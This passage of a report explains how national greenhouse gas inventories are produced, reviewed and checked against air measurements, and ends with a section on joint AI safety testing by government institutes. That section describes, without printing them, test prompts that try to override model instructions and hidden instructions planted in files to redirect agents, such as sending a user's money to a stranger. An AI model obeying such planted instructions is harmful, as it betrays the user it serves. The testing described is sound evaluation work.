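Science and politics are not fully separate in this process, because governments also nominate IPCC authors and approve the finished text. More than 250 authors worked on the 2006 guidelines. Experts reviewed the draft twice, with governments joining the second round, and together they submitted over 6,000 comments. The panel then adopted the guidelines at a meeting in Mauritius in April 2006.

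One of the last disputes concerned land that people flood, for example to make a reservoir. According to the IPCC's record of the meeting, a special group had to settle whether certain methods belonged in the main text or in an appendix. The placement mattered because a country's inventory can be complete without a source that appears only in an appendix.

The IPCC published the first guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 1996. The treaty's members then asked for more help with uncertainty, and in 2000 the IPCC responded with *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, which supplemented the 1996 text.

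| Text | What it contributed | Status under the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **1996 Revised Guidelines** | Revised the original methods | Replaced by the 2006 text |
| **2000 Good Practice Guidance** | Decision trees, uncertainty, priorities among sources, recalculation and quality checks | Merged into the 2006 text |
| **2006 Guidelines** | One combined text, with more gases and sources and new default factors | Mandatory |
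| **2013 Wetlands Supplement** | Further methods for wetlands | Encouraged |
| **2019 Refinement** | Newer default factors, and methods for new technologies and gaps in the 2006 text | Voluntary |

The current rules come from the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), which governments adopted to carry out the Paris Agreement of 2015. Every country must use the 2006 guidelines and any later version that the agreement's members adopt together. Countries should also "make every effort" to use the recommended tier for key categories, but they are not required to.

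Treaty members took years to adopt the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. In 2008 they were still considering whether to use them, and according to Zijlema, the Netherlands did not have to follow them in its international reports until 2015. Developing countries' first reports under the Paris rules were due at the end of 2024.

Changing the standard slowly gives countries the time they need to retrain staff and recalculate old figures, but the mandatory text is now 20 years old. The Netherlands took the 2019 Refinement into account when it updated its fuel list in 2021, while other countries are free to ignore it. Two countries can therefore use different default factors for the same source and both comply.

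### Flexibility for developing countries

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit a biennial transparency report, which includes the national inventory, every two years. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet certain requirements can apply weaker versions of them:

| Subject | Standard rule | Minimum with flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Gases** | Seven | CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others that the country has reported before or covers in its climate target |
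| **Years** | Every year since 1990 | The reference year or period for the country's climate target, and every year since 2020 |
| **Most recent data** | No more than two years old | No more than three years old |
| **Key categories** | Sources that make up 95% of emissions | Sources that make up 85% |
| **Uncertainty** | Numerical estimates for all sources | A written discussion for key categories, if the data for a numerical estimate are lacking |
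| **Quality-control plan** | Required | Encouraged |

Each country decides whether it needs this flexibility. It must say which rules it is relaxing, what prevents it from meeting them and when it expects to improve. Expert reviewers cannot question whether the country lacks the capacity, but they can object if it goes below the minimum, for example by using a threshold of 80% for key categories. The least developed countries and small island states can also decide whether to submit the information at all.

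Flexibility makes inventories less comparable, though a country that had to meet every requirement at once might report nothing. A total that covers three gases will be lower than one that covers seven, even if the two countries emit the same amount. But countries can mark the gaps with a special code in their data tables, so an analyst can limit a comparison to the gases that both report.

The weakness is that each country sets its own deadline for improving. The rules do not prevent a government with enough money and staff from claiming flexibility to avoid inconvenient work, and reviewers could not challenge the claim.

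### Software, training and small teams

The IPCC wrote the 2006 guidelines with poorer countries in mind. According to its brochure for them, countries with fewer resources can still use comparable methods. A small inventory team can start with national or international statistics, look up default factors and do the Tier 1 calculations on ready-made worksheets. The IPCC also provides inventory software, and the UNFCCC secretariat provides reporting tools. International funds, mainly the Global Environment Facility, help pay for the reports.

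UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) draws on developing countries' first reports and ten written submissions from countries and groups of countries. More than 20 countries reported having only a few trained experts and a small central team, so they could lose much of their expertise when one or two people left. More than 20 also reported relying heavily on international consultants to compile inventories and project future emissions.

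A consultant can produce a good inventory, but if the consultant leaves with the spreadsheets and nobody in the ministry knows how they work, the country may have to start again two years later. It may also struggle to recalculate emissions for past years, which requires knowing how the old figures were produced.

Funding is often intermittent too. Many countries said that support came as separate, short-term projects, and that slow applications to the Global Environment Facility delayed their work. Some had few permanent staff dedicated to reporting, and some had weak or no legal requirements for other institutions to supply data regularly.

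The IPCC's software and the UNFCCC's reporting tools used different names for emission categories, and data was hard to transfer from one to the other. Island states complained that the reporting tools suited larger countries with higher emissions. Many countries had gaps in their data on farming, forests, energy and waste, and many lacked the skills to use higher-tier methods for key categories.

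Developing countries had a reason to stress these difficulties, because the secretariat was gathering views for talks about financial and technical support. But countries with too few staff to submit a report are missing from much of the evidence, so the synthesis may understate the problem.

### Why do countries use the guidelines?

By June 5, 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, 91 of the roughly 150 developing countries in the Paris Agreement had submitted their first biennial transparency reports. That is a large number for a demanding new system, but it doesn't show how well countries applied the methods. The surveys of drug regulators found a wide gap between adopting a guideline and following it, and there could be a similar gap in emissions reporting.

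Governments and companies use parts of the IPCC's system outside treaty reporting, which suggests that they find it useful. The European Environment Agency's *Emission Inventory Guidebook* (2006), a manual for estimating air pollution, uses the IPCC's idea of tiers to make methods more alike. Companies in the EU's carbon market can calculate their emissions using the Dutch fuel list, which contains many IPCC defaults. Many developing countries also said that the new reporting system had improved coordination between ministries and helped them plan climate policy.

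Treaty obligations seem to matter most for when countries adopt new methods. The 2006 guidelines were available for years before the Netherlands completely revised its fuel list in 2015, and Zijlema attributes the revision to the new obligation. The Netherlands had the expertise to switch earlier, but little reason to while other countries were still reporting under the old methods.

Funded help may do more than obligation to get poorer countries to report. Many said that outside support had been essential to preparing their reports. The 91 countries include 27 least developed countries and small island states, which reported voluntarily. They may have wanted better data for their own planning or hoped that a good report would attract climate finance, but the synthesis does not separate these motives. If grants were the main reason, some of these countries may stop reporting when the funding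 ends.

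## What do reviews and air measurements find in national emissions reports?

After a country submits its biennial transparency report, experts from other countries check it in a technical expert review under the Paris Agreement. They work from documents and the government's answers to their questions. Atmospheric scientists can check some of the same figures by measuring gases in the air, and they sometimes find emissions that do not appear in any document.

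### Inside a review

According to the UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, the UNFCCC secretariat picks reviewers from a roster of people nominated by governments and international organizations. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It also has a generalist and specialists in energy, industry, farming, land use and waste. New reviewers must pass exams, and everyone must declare conflicts of interest.

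The reviewers read the inventory and normally send their first questions at least four weeks before the main review week. They look for gaps, unexplained changes between years, and figures far from those of other countries. In one of the handbook's sample questions, a country's emission factor for solid fuels burned in homes is between 72.2 and 75.3 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, well below the default of 94.6 for ordinary bituminous coal.

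That could be an error, or it could be correct if households got roughly 40% of this energy from gas made from coal (default factor 44.4). The handbook therefore advises reviewers to ask which fuels the figure covers and where the factors came from, rather than why the figure differs from other countries', because the government may not know.

During the review week, the experts may work from home, meet in Bonn to examine three or four countries, or visit the country under review. For UNFCCC's *technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report of Portugal*, for example, they spent March 23–27, 2026, in Lisbon. A visit lets them go through detailed calculation files with the people who compiled them. Such a visit resembles a drug inspector's audit, but the reviewers do not measure the emissions themselves.

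The team then lists areas for improvement. The government has a month to comment on the draft, or up to three months if the country is a developing one, and the secretariat publishes the final version. The team should finish within a year of starting.

The team issues a finding as a "recommendation" if the country has broken a mandatory rule, or as an "encouragement" if it has not followed a weaker provision. Under UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026), a developing country that uses its flexibility to report older data gets a recommendation only if the data are older than the relaxed limit of three years.

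Many early review findings concerned how countries produce their figures. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) describes common needs, including better data collection, uncertainty analysis and quality control, in Andorra, Guyana, Kazakhstan, Panama, South Africa and Türkiye. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement do not calculate substitute estimates, so a total changes only if the government recalculates it.

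Reviewers must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and they may not judge whether a country has achieved its climate target. Some countries have promised larger cuts on condition that they receive money or technology. Under the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), the country itself assesses whether those conditions were met. If it decides they were not, reviewers normally do not assess its progress toward the larger cut.

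### When reviewers could change the numbers

Reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions targets for industrialized countries. If a country left out a source or estimated it badly, the review team asked for a correction. If the country did not provide a satisfactory one, the team could calculate its own figure, called an adjustment.

Adjustments were deliberately unfavorable to the country. Suppose it had left out emissions from its landfills, and the reviewers estimated them at 500,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 40%. Under the rules, the reviewers would multiply an estimate that uncertain by 1.12 and add 560,000 tonnes to the country's total. A government could usually get a lower total by producing a sound estimate itself. If adjustments raised the country's total by more than 7% in a single year, it could also lose the right to trade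 emission permits with other countries.

Reviews led to some sizable corrections before the trading period began in 2008. Each country's permitted emissions depended on its emissions in a baseline year, usually 1990, so a country gained from a high baseline. Ireland's baseline fell from 55.8 million to 55.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent between its initial report and the end of the review. This cut was only 0.3%, but Ireland could emit 113% of its baseline in each of five years, so its allowance shrank by almost a million tonnes.

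Greece's baseline fell by more, from 111.1 million to 107.0 million tonnes. Its target allowed it to emit 125% of the baseline each year, so the revision reduced its allowance by about 25 million tonnes over five years.

Greece then had a second problem. When reviewers visited Athens in April 2007, the government was moving responsibility for the inventory from one institution to another. The reviewers doubted that the new arrangements provided enough trained staff and clear procedures. In December 2007, they raised a "question of implementation", which sent the matter to the protocol's Compliance Committee.

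On April 17, 2008, the committee's enforcement branch ruled that Greece was breaking the rules on national inventory systems and suspended it from Kyoto's trading mechanisms. After Greece submitted a plan to fix the problems and went through another review, the branch restored its rights on November 13.

The branch suspended Greece because it doubted that the country could keep producing reliable emissions figures. Nobody had shown that Greece was falsifying them. European drug regulators similarly rejected Synapse's studies without deciding whether anyone had lied. The threat to trading rights gave Greece a reason to act quickly, but it is hard to say how much the suspension itself achieved, because Greece argued during the case that its new arrangements were already working. The branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania over problems with their inventory systems.

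### What happens to countries that don't report

The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee too, but it cannot suspend a country's rights. According to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), the committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over overdue climate targets and missing reports. It wrote to the governments and offered to consult them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, another 13 countries that were required to report submitted their reports.

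The letters may have helped, though some of these governments could have been waiting for funds or finishing reports that were already late. As of July 10, 2026, 14 of the 119 countries that had to report had not submitted everything, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Twelve countries with an overdue target or report had not answered any of the committee's notifications.

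The committee has even less power over reports submitted with errors. It may discuss "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules only if the country agrees. By July 2026, it had considered 43 final review reports and was still working out what should count as significant or persistent.

A late report can have a commercial cost. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (2026) reports that carbon trading under the Paris Agreement depends on timely and accurate reports, and that market participants were worried about dozens of late ones. This gives a country a reason to report that does not depend on the committee, but only if it wants to sell emission reductions.

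After the expert review, each country also presents its progress in public and takes questions from other governments. Cogswell (2026), in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable*, describes this process as an opportunity for accountability and learning. Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round of reporting a solid start, but finds that the public questioning has drawn far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers envisioned.

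### Too few reviewers

The first reports were due by December 31, 2024, and 88 countries met the deadline. Others reported over the next two years, while the secretariat worked through the reviews:

| Date | First reports submitted | Reviews carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **September 30, 2025** | 110 | 40 |
| **July 10, 2026** | At least 133 | 84 |
| **November 19, 2026** | 140 | 112 |

The November figures come from a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Draft text prepared under COP 31 Presidency consultations* (2026). Governments failed to agree on the decision (Stiell, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, 2026), but this does not cast doubt on the counts. EnviroNews Nigeria reports 50 reviews by the end of 2025, three of them in 2024, so the number rose from 47 in 2025 to 62 in less than eleven months of 2026.

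Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) had estimated in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* that if every country reported in 2024, the reviews would need about three times as many experts as the earlier processes had in 2017 and 2018. The secretariat would need about 98 staff to coordinate them, compared with roughly 25 at the time. They proposed paying reviewers, at a total cost of about $4 million a year.

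Countries did not all report at once, so the secretariat never faced the full load assumed in the estimate. But experts were still scarce. By September 2025, reviews of 46 countries had required 335 expert participations, or about seven per country. At that rate, reviewing all 140 reports would take about 1,000 participations. The secretariat said that more and more experts from developed countries were declining to take part because they lacked funding or had other work. In May 2026, its plans for the rest of that year and 2027 still depended on extra money.

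The shortage has mostly caused delay. In November 2026, 28 of the 140 reports had not been reviewed, and the second reports were due in six weeks. A government in that position has to write its second report without reviewers' comments on its first. Final review reports take longer still. By September 30, 2025, the secretariat had published only 11 for the 40 reviews carried out.

### Estimating emissions from the air

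A reviewer can notice that a country has left out landfills, because nearly every country has them. But if a factory secretly vents a gas, or a pipeline leaks where nobody has looked, the inventory may look complete and consistent and still be wrong. Instruments that measure the air can detect the gas whether or not anyone has recorded its release.

Scientists estimate emissions from air measurements with a calculation called an atmospheric inversion. They measure the concentration of a gas at a station or from a satellite and subtract the background level, which the air would have had without those emissions. They then use a weather model to work out where the air had been and how much a source in each place would have raised the concentration. Finally, a computer searches for the pattern of emissions that best fits all the measurements.

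Suppose a region's inventory gives methane emissions of 100,000 tonnes a year, with a standard uncertainty of 30,000. A station downwind measures 30 parts per billion more methane than the background. According to the weather model, every 1,000 tonnes of annual emissions should add 0.2 parts per billion, so the air measurements imply emissions of 30 ÷ 0.2 × 1,000, or 150,000 tonnes. If errors in the measurements and the weather model give this figure a standard uncertainty of 20,000, the two estimates can be combined by weighting each by one over its uncertainty squared, as in a key comparison:

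(100,000 ÷ 30,000² + 150,000 ÷ 20,000²) ÷ (1 ÷ 30,000² + 1 ÷ 20,000²) ≈ 135,000 tonnes

The standard uncertainty of the result is about 17,000 tonnes. Real inversions do the same for thousands of measurements and places at once.

The emissions estimate is lower than the air measurements alone would suggest because the calculation started from the inventory's figure, which kept the result closer to that figure. An inversion that starts from the official inventory is therefore not fully independent of it, and scientists often repeat the calculation with other starting estimates.

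The weather model can also be wrong. If gas from the ground mixes through the lowest 1,000 meters of air but the model uses 800, the calculated rise in concentration per tonne will be 25% too high. The scientists will then underestimate emissions by 20%, and more readings from the same station will not fix the error.

The method works best for industrial gases that have no natural source. Methane is harder, because wetlands also release it. CO2 from fuel is harder still, because plants and soils absorb and release far more CO2 than people emit. Fuel statistics are usually a better guide to a country's CO2 emissions from energy.

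### The missing reductions in HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for nonstick plastics. Countries count each tonne of HFC-23 as 12,400 tonnes of CO2 in their national inventories. Factories can destroy the gas by burning it. From 2015, China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, set up programs to do this.

Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that these programs should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Measurements at remote stations showed that emissions had risen instead. In 2018 they reached 15,900 tonnes, plus or minus 900, the highest on record and equivalent to almost 200 million tonnes of CO2.

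The global total is fairly easy to calculate because HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries, so nearly everything factories release adds to the concentration. But the total does not show where the gas came from. In 2023, Hyeri Park and colleagues estimated emissions from eastern China using measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and models of the winds that reach it. Their estimate for 2019 was 9,500 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. From 2015 to 2019, the gap between their estimates and the emissions expected under China's program accounted for 47% of the global mismatch, plus or minus 11 percentage points.

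The measurements do not explain the gap. Factories may have run their incinerators less than they reported, someone may have made HCFC-22 without declaring it, or other industrial processes may also release HFC-23. In 2024, Ben Adam and colleagues concluded that those other processes could explain only a small part of the difference, though their estimate was very uncertain. They found that global HFC-23 emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, but that emissions in 2021 were still about five times what countries reported.

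Much of this reporting took place under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, so the case is not a test of Paris reviews. But a Paris review would have had the same difficulty, because a team in a ministry can check whether a factory's records support the inventory figure but cannot find a production line that has no records.

### Methane, and inventories that were too high

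Lu Shen and colleagues (2023) used 22 months of data from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, to estimate methane emissions from oil, gas and coal in countries around the world. They estimated that oil and gas emitted 62.7 million tonnes a year, plus or minus 11.5 million, which was 30% more than countries reported to the UNFCCC. This implies a reported total of about 48 million tonnes, which is below even the bottom of their range, 51.2 million. They attributed most of the difference to underreporting by the largest emitters, including the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan.

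A government can underreport emissions without being dishonest. As in the earlier example of two gas-producing countries, it can follow the guidelines and still miss half its leaks.

Results from the United States suggest that long experience with inventories does not prevent underestimates. In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported, from nearly a million aircraft measurements of oil and gas sites, that operators in six regions were losing an average of 2.95% of the gas they produced, about three times the rate in the national inventory. The confidence interval was narrow, from 2.79% to 3.14%, but it applies only to those regions, which produced about half the country's onshore oil and under a third of its gas. Losses ranged from 0.75% in one region to 9.63% in another, so the national rate could be quite different.

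Some governments use air measurements to check their own inventories. The United Kingdom measures gases from a network of tall masts and coastal stations, and publishes a comparison with its official figures alongside the inventory. In 2021, Alistair Manning and colleagues estimated that the UK's emissions of HFCs, the family of gases that includes HFC-23, averaged 73% of the official figure for 2008–2018 (range 62% to 83%). The difference was 4.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year (range 2.7 million to 5.9 million).

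So Britain had been reporting more than it emitted. An earlier study of the HFC used in car air conditioners had pointed to a likely reason. The inventory assumed that garages refilled the systems more often than they did. This was probably an honest mistake, since it made Britain's emissions look worse. Reviewers might easily miss it, because an assumed refill rate can look reasonable on paper.

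In Switzerland, air measurements and the national inventory agreed. Stephan Henne and colleagues estimated in 2016 from air measurements that the country emitted 196,000 tonnes of methane a year, plus or minus 18,000, while the inventory figure was 206,000, plus or minus 33,000. This agreement makes a large missing source unlikely, but a missing source of, say, 5,000 tonnes a year could go undetected because it is well within the uncertainty of both figures.

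### A gap that comes from definitions

The biggest mismatch between national reports and independent estimates is in CO2 from land use, and bad data explains little of it. A 2023 study by Giacomo Grassi and colleagues compared countries' inventories with the global models that climate scientists use. In the models, land use released an average of 4.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2000–2020, while in the inventories it absorbed 1.9 billion. The gap of 6.7 billion tonnes is larger than the annual CO2 emissions of the United States.

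Most of the gap arises because the two groups count different things as human-caused. Trees grow faster when the air contains more CO2, and in some places warming has lengthened the growing season. Suppose a country's managed forests absorb 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with 7 million due to these changes and 3 million to replanting and regrowth after logging. The country can report all 10 million, because the IPCC's guidelines treat everything that happens on managed land as human-caused. The global models count only the 3 million as a result of land use and treat the rest as a natural response.

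Countries also classify more forest as managed than the modelers do. When Grassi and colleagues added the extra growth in countries' managed forests to the models' figures, most of the gap disappeared.

An analyst who saw only the original totals might have accused dozens of governments of overstating how much carbon their forests absorb. The difference in definitions still matters for policy because scientists use the models' definition to calculate when the world must reach net zero, while governments use their own to measure progress. In 2023, Matthew Gidden and colleagues recalculated the scientists' scenarios using the governments' definition and found that the world would have to reach net zero up to five years earlier. Without this adjustment, a country could appear to meet the scientific target partly by counting tree growth that the scientists had already assumed would happen.

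### The United States stops reporting

The United States submitted its first biennial transparency report in December 2024. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on January 20, 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, a year after the formal notice. The compliance committee's July 2026 report puts the agreement's membership at 194. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) lists the countries expected to submit in the next round, and as of May 2026 the United States was not among them.

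The duty to submit an inventory every year comes from the UNFCCC, the older treaty, so leaving the Paris Agreement did not end it, but the US government missed the April 2025 deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency had already compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published it that May. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC as well. A withdrawal takes effect at least a year after formal notice.

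The data needed for future inventories are also at risk. Thousands of large American facilities report their emissions under an Environmental Protection Agency program, which the agency proposed in September 2025 to end for most types of facility. Without those data, a later government that wanted to resume reporting would have to estimate emissions for some of the missing years.

No other government could penalize the United States for any of this. Reviewers can't examine a report that a country doesn't submit, and the Paris compliance committee has no role once a country has left the agreement. But Kyoto's stronger penalties might not have helped. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Canada was on course to miss its Kyoto target by a wide margin and announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. Penalties work on countries that want to stay in an agreement, as Greece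 did, but can give others a reason to leave.

Other countries have continued reporting despite the American withdrawal. In spring 2026, Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and most EU members submitted their annual inventories. However, *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026), from the American climate-policy organization C2ES, lists the withdrawal among the reasons governments find it harder to reach consensus at climate talks. That is a problem for the reporting system because its members must agree on any change to its rules, which they are due to review by 2028.

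Scientists can still estimate some American emissions from satellites and ground stations without the government's cooperation. They would find it harder to replace the inventory's detail on individual fuels, industries and farming practices. Their instruments also need public money, much of it from the governments whose emissions they help check. In the draft that failed in November 2026, negotiators warned of threats to the continuity of long-term observations from the ground and space.

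## How far have governments aligned their AI tests?

Governments agreed in 1992 to report their emissions by comparable methods, but they began comparing AI tests only in November 2024. That month, the United States brought together government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group, which does not include China, was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as also a change of mandate, toward the science of testing.

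The members have run three joint testing exercises and published one guidance document.

### Agreement after debugging

In the first exercise, the 2024 pilot with Llama-3.1 405B, Singapore and the United States got nearly the same score on the math test GSM8K once they had aligned their settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported a British score of 94.8 ± 0.6, compared with 96.4 ± 0.5 for the United States.

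Those margins are about one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set. The British and American scores differ by 1.6 points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8, so the gap is about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. But both institutes asked the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and the true uncertainty of the difference is probably smaller. The institutes' methods may therefore still have differed. One possible difference is the set of eight worked examples in the prompt, which the American and Singaporean institutes both used and the British institute apparently did not.

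On SQuAD2.0, the reading test, the institutes explained why their scores differed but did not eliminate the difference. Singapore gave the model four worked examples without asking it to reason step by step, and got 77.5, about midway between the British and American scores. The institutes reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies without naming one as correct. They also discussed preregistration, in which testers write down their method before they start.

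Only the American institute ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and a machine grader

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which focused on evaluating AI models in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* summarized it in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

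The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started from 699 English prompts, which included requests for help with crimes or copyright violations, requests for private information, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated the prompts by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

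Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third language model, the judge, marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people from the institutes then marked the same responses. Kenya's institute marked those in Kiswahili, for example, and South Korea's marked those in Korean. The human markers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions.

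The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness, as Japan's analysis of 400 Japanese responses from each model shows:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Caught by the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 81 | 41 | 40 |
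| **Model 2** | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge never rejected a response that people had accepted, but it accepted 59 of the 111 that they had judged unacceptable. Most of Model 2's responses were acceptable, so the judge could agree with people 95% of the time while missing almost two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. A regulator who allowed up to 15% unacceptable responses would fail Model 1 on the human count (20%) but pass it on the judge's (10%).

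The judge often made mistakes when a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

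Human grading had its own problems. The Japanese graders could see which model had produced a response and how the judge had rated it, which may have influenced them. A single native speaker graded the Telugu responses. Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one changed their mind on a second reading. French and English graders reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because they differed on how much detail made an answer usable.

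Translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy" and sounds more innocent. Differences in national law could also change the correct answer. One prompt was based on the assumption that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was still under copyright. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and the copyright had expired there in 2016. Two institutes can therefore use the same prompt and settings and still disagree about what is acceptable, much as drug regulators can interpret the same rat tumor differently.

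Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with nearly the same settings as Singapore. Comparing their scores with Singapore's could have shown how much a score depends on who runs the test, but the main findings do not include this comparison. The exercise therefore revealed more about languages and graders than about whether different institutes get the same results.

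### Testing agents

The third exercise, published on July 17, 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The list of participants includes every member except the United States, although the testers used American software for one benchmark.

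*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or leak private information. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, for example because two people in the address book had the same name. An agent could pass by refusing the harmful task, ignoring the hidden instruction, or asking the user which person they meant.

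One agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These figures are hard to interpret as measures of safety, because an agent could also fail an innocent task if it couldn't use the tools. A more competent agent could therefore score higher without having better judgment. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

The exercise used two judge models this time. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.

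France tried a different judge prompt and another model. South Korea varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step. It found no significant effect on how safely the agent behaved.

The second strand, led by the United Kingdom, came closer to a comparison between institutes. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on 119 hacking exercises, with 40 from Cybench and 79 from an easier set called InterCode. They used the same baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each institute then varied different settings.

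Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools made a significant difference. Higher temperatures reduced model E's success rate but not model F's. However, the testers had also set two other randomness controls differently for the two models, so the comparison was not clean.

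UK AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F, but the full report attributes it to Model E. The full report is probably right, since two separate analyses in it point to Model E. However, it does not identify the models, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to check.

### Set beside a key comparison

The AI exercises had some of the elements that metrologists use in a key comparison to check whether institutes agree:

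| Element | First exercise (2024) | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise, hacking strand (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common test item** | One model, same questions | Two models, same prompts in translation | Two models, same tasks |
| **Common protocol** | Broad strategy only | Yes, but Singapore produced the main results | Yes, for the baseline |
| **Reference value** | None | Human grades, for checking the judge only | None |
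| **Stated uncertainty** | Two of three institutes | Not given with the headline figures | Yes, for pooled results |
| **Each institute's deviation** | Scores published, but no deviations | No | No |

The test item is the easiest part to standardize, because institutes can all download the same model instead of shipping one object between laboratories. But the copies may behave differently if one institute runs a compressed version to save memory.

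Metrologists usually calculate a reference value from the participants' own results, so the lack of one here is a smaller problem than it looks. The three GSM8K scores would almost have been enough to calculate one, but Singapore gave no uncertainty for its score, so nobody could have weighted it properly.

The lack of results by institute matters more. In the hacking strand, the preferred statistical model had terms for the AI model, the benchmark, temperature, tools, prompts and tokens, but none for the institute that ran the test. If the institute that tested high temperatures also had computers that crashed more often, the crashes would appear in the analysis as an effect of temperature.

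There is little evidence that institutes now get the same results. In the clearest case, Singapore and the United States got matching results on GSM8K after sharing code and correcting errors together. This shows that institutes can find the cause of a discrepancy, but a stronger test would be whether their scores on a new benchmark match before they see each other's.

The institutes have also worked together outside the Network's exercises. The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary", so the results could not show whether the two institutes would have reached the same findings on the same test.

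The July 2025 exercise appears to be the latest joint test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, describes new guidance and essays by members but mentions no new joint test.

### What the members agreed in writing

The members have made more progress in agreeing on written principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on after their San Diego meeting. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on what evaluators should keep secret.

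In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these principles into more detailed advice for third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build. The Network says the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated testing, and the guidance refers readers to that document at almost every step. Three of the guidance's design principles follow the American text: make results comparable, make test conditions resemble real use, and control costs. The guidance cites NIST's first public draft.

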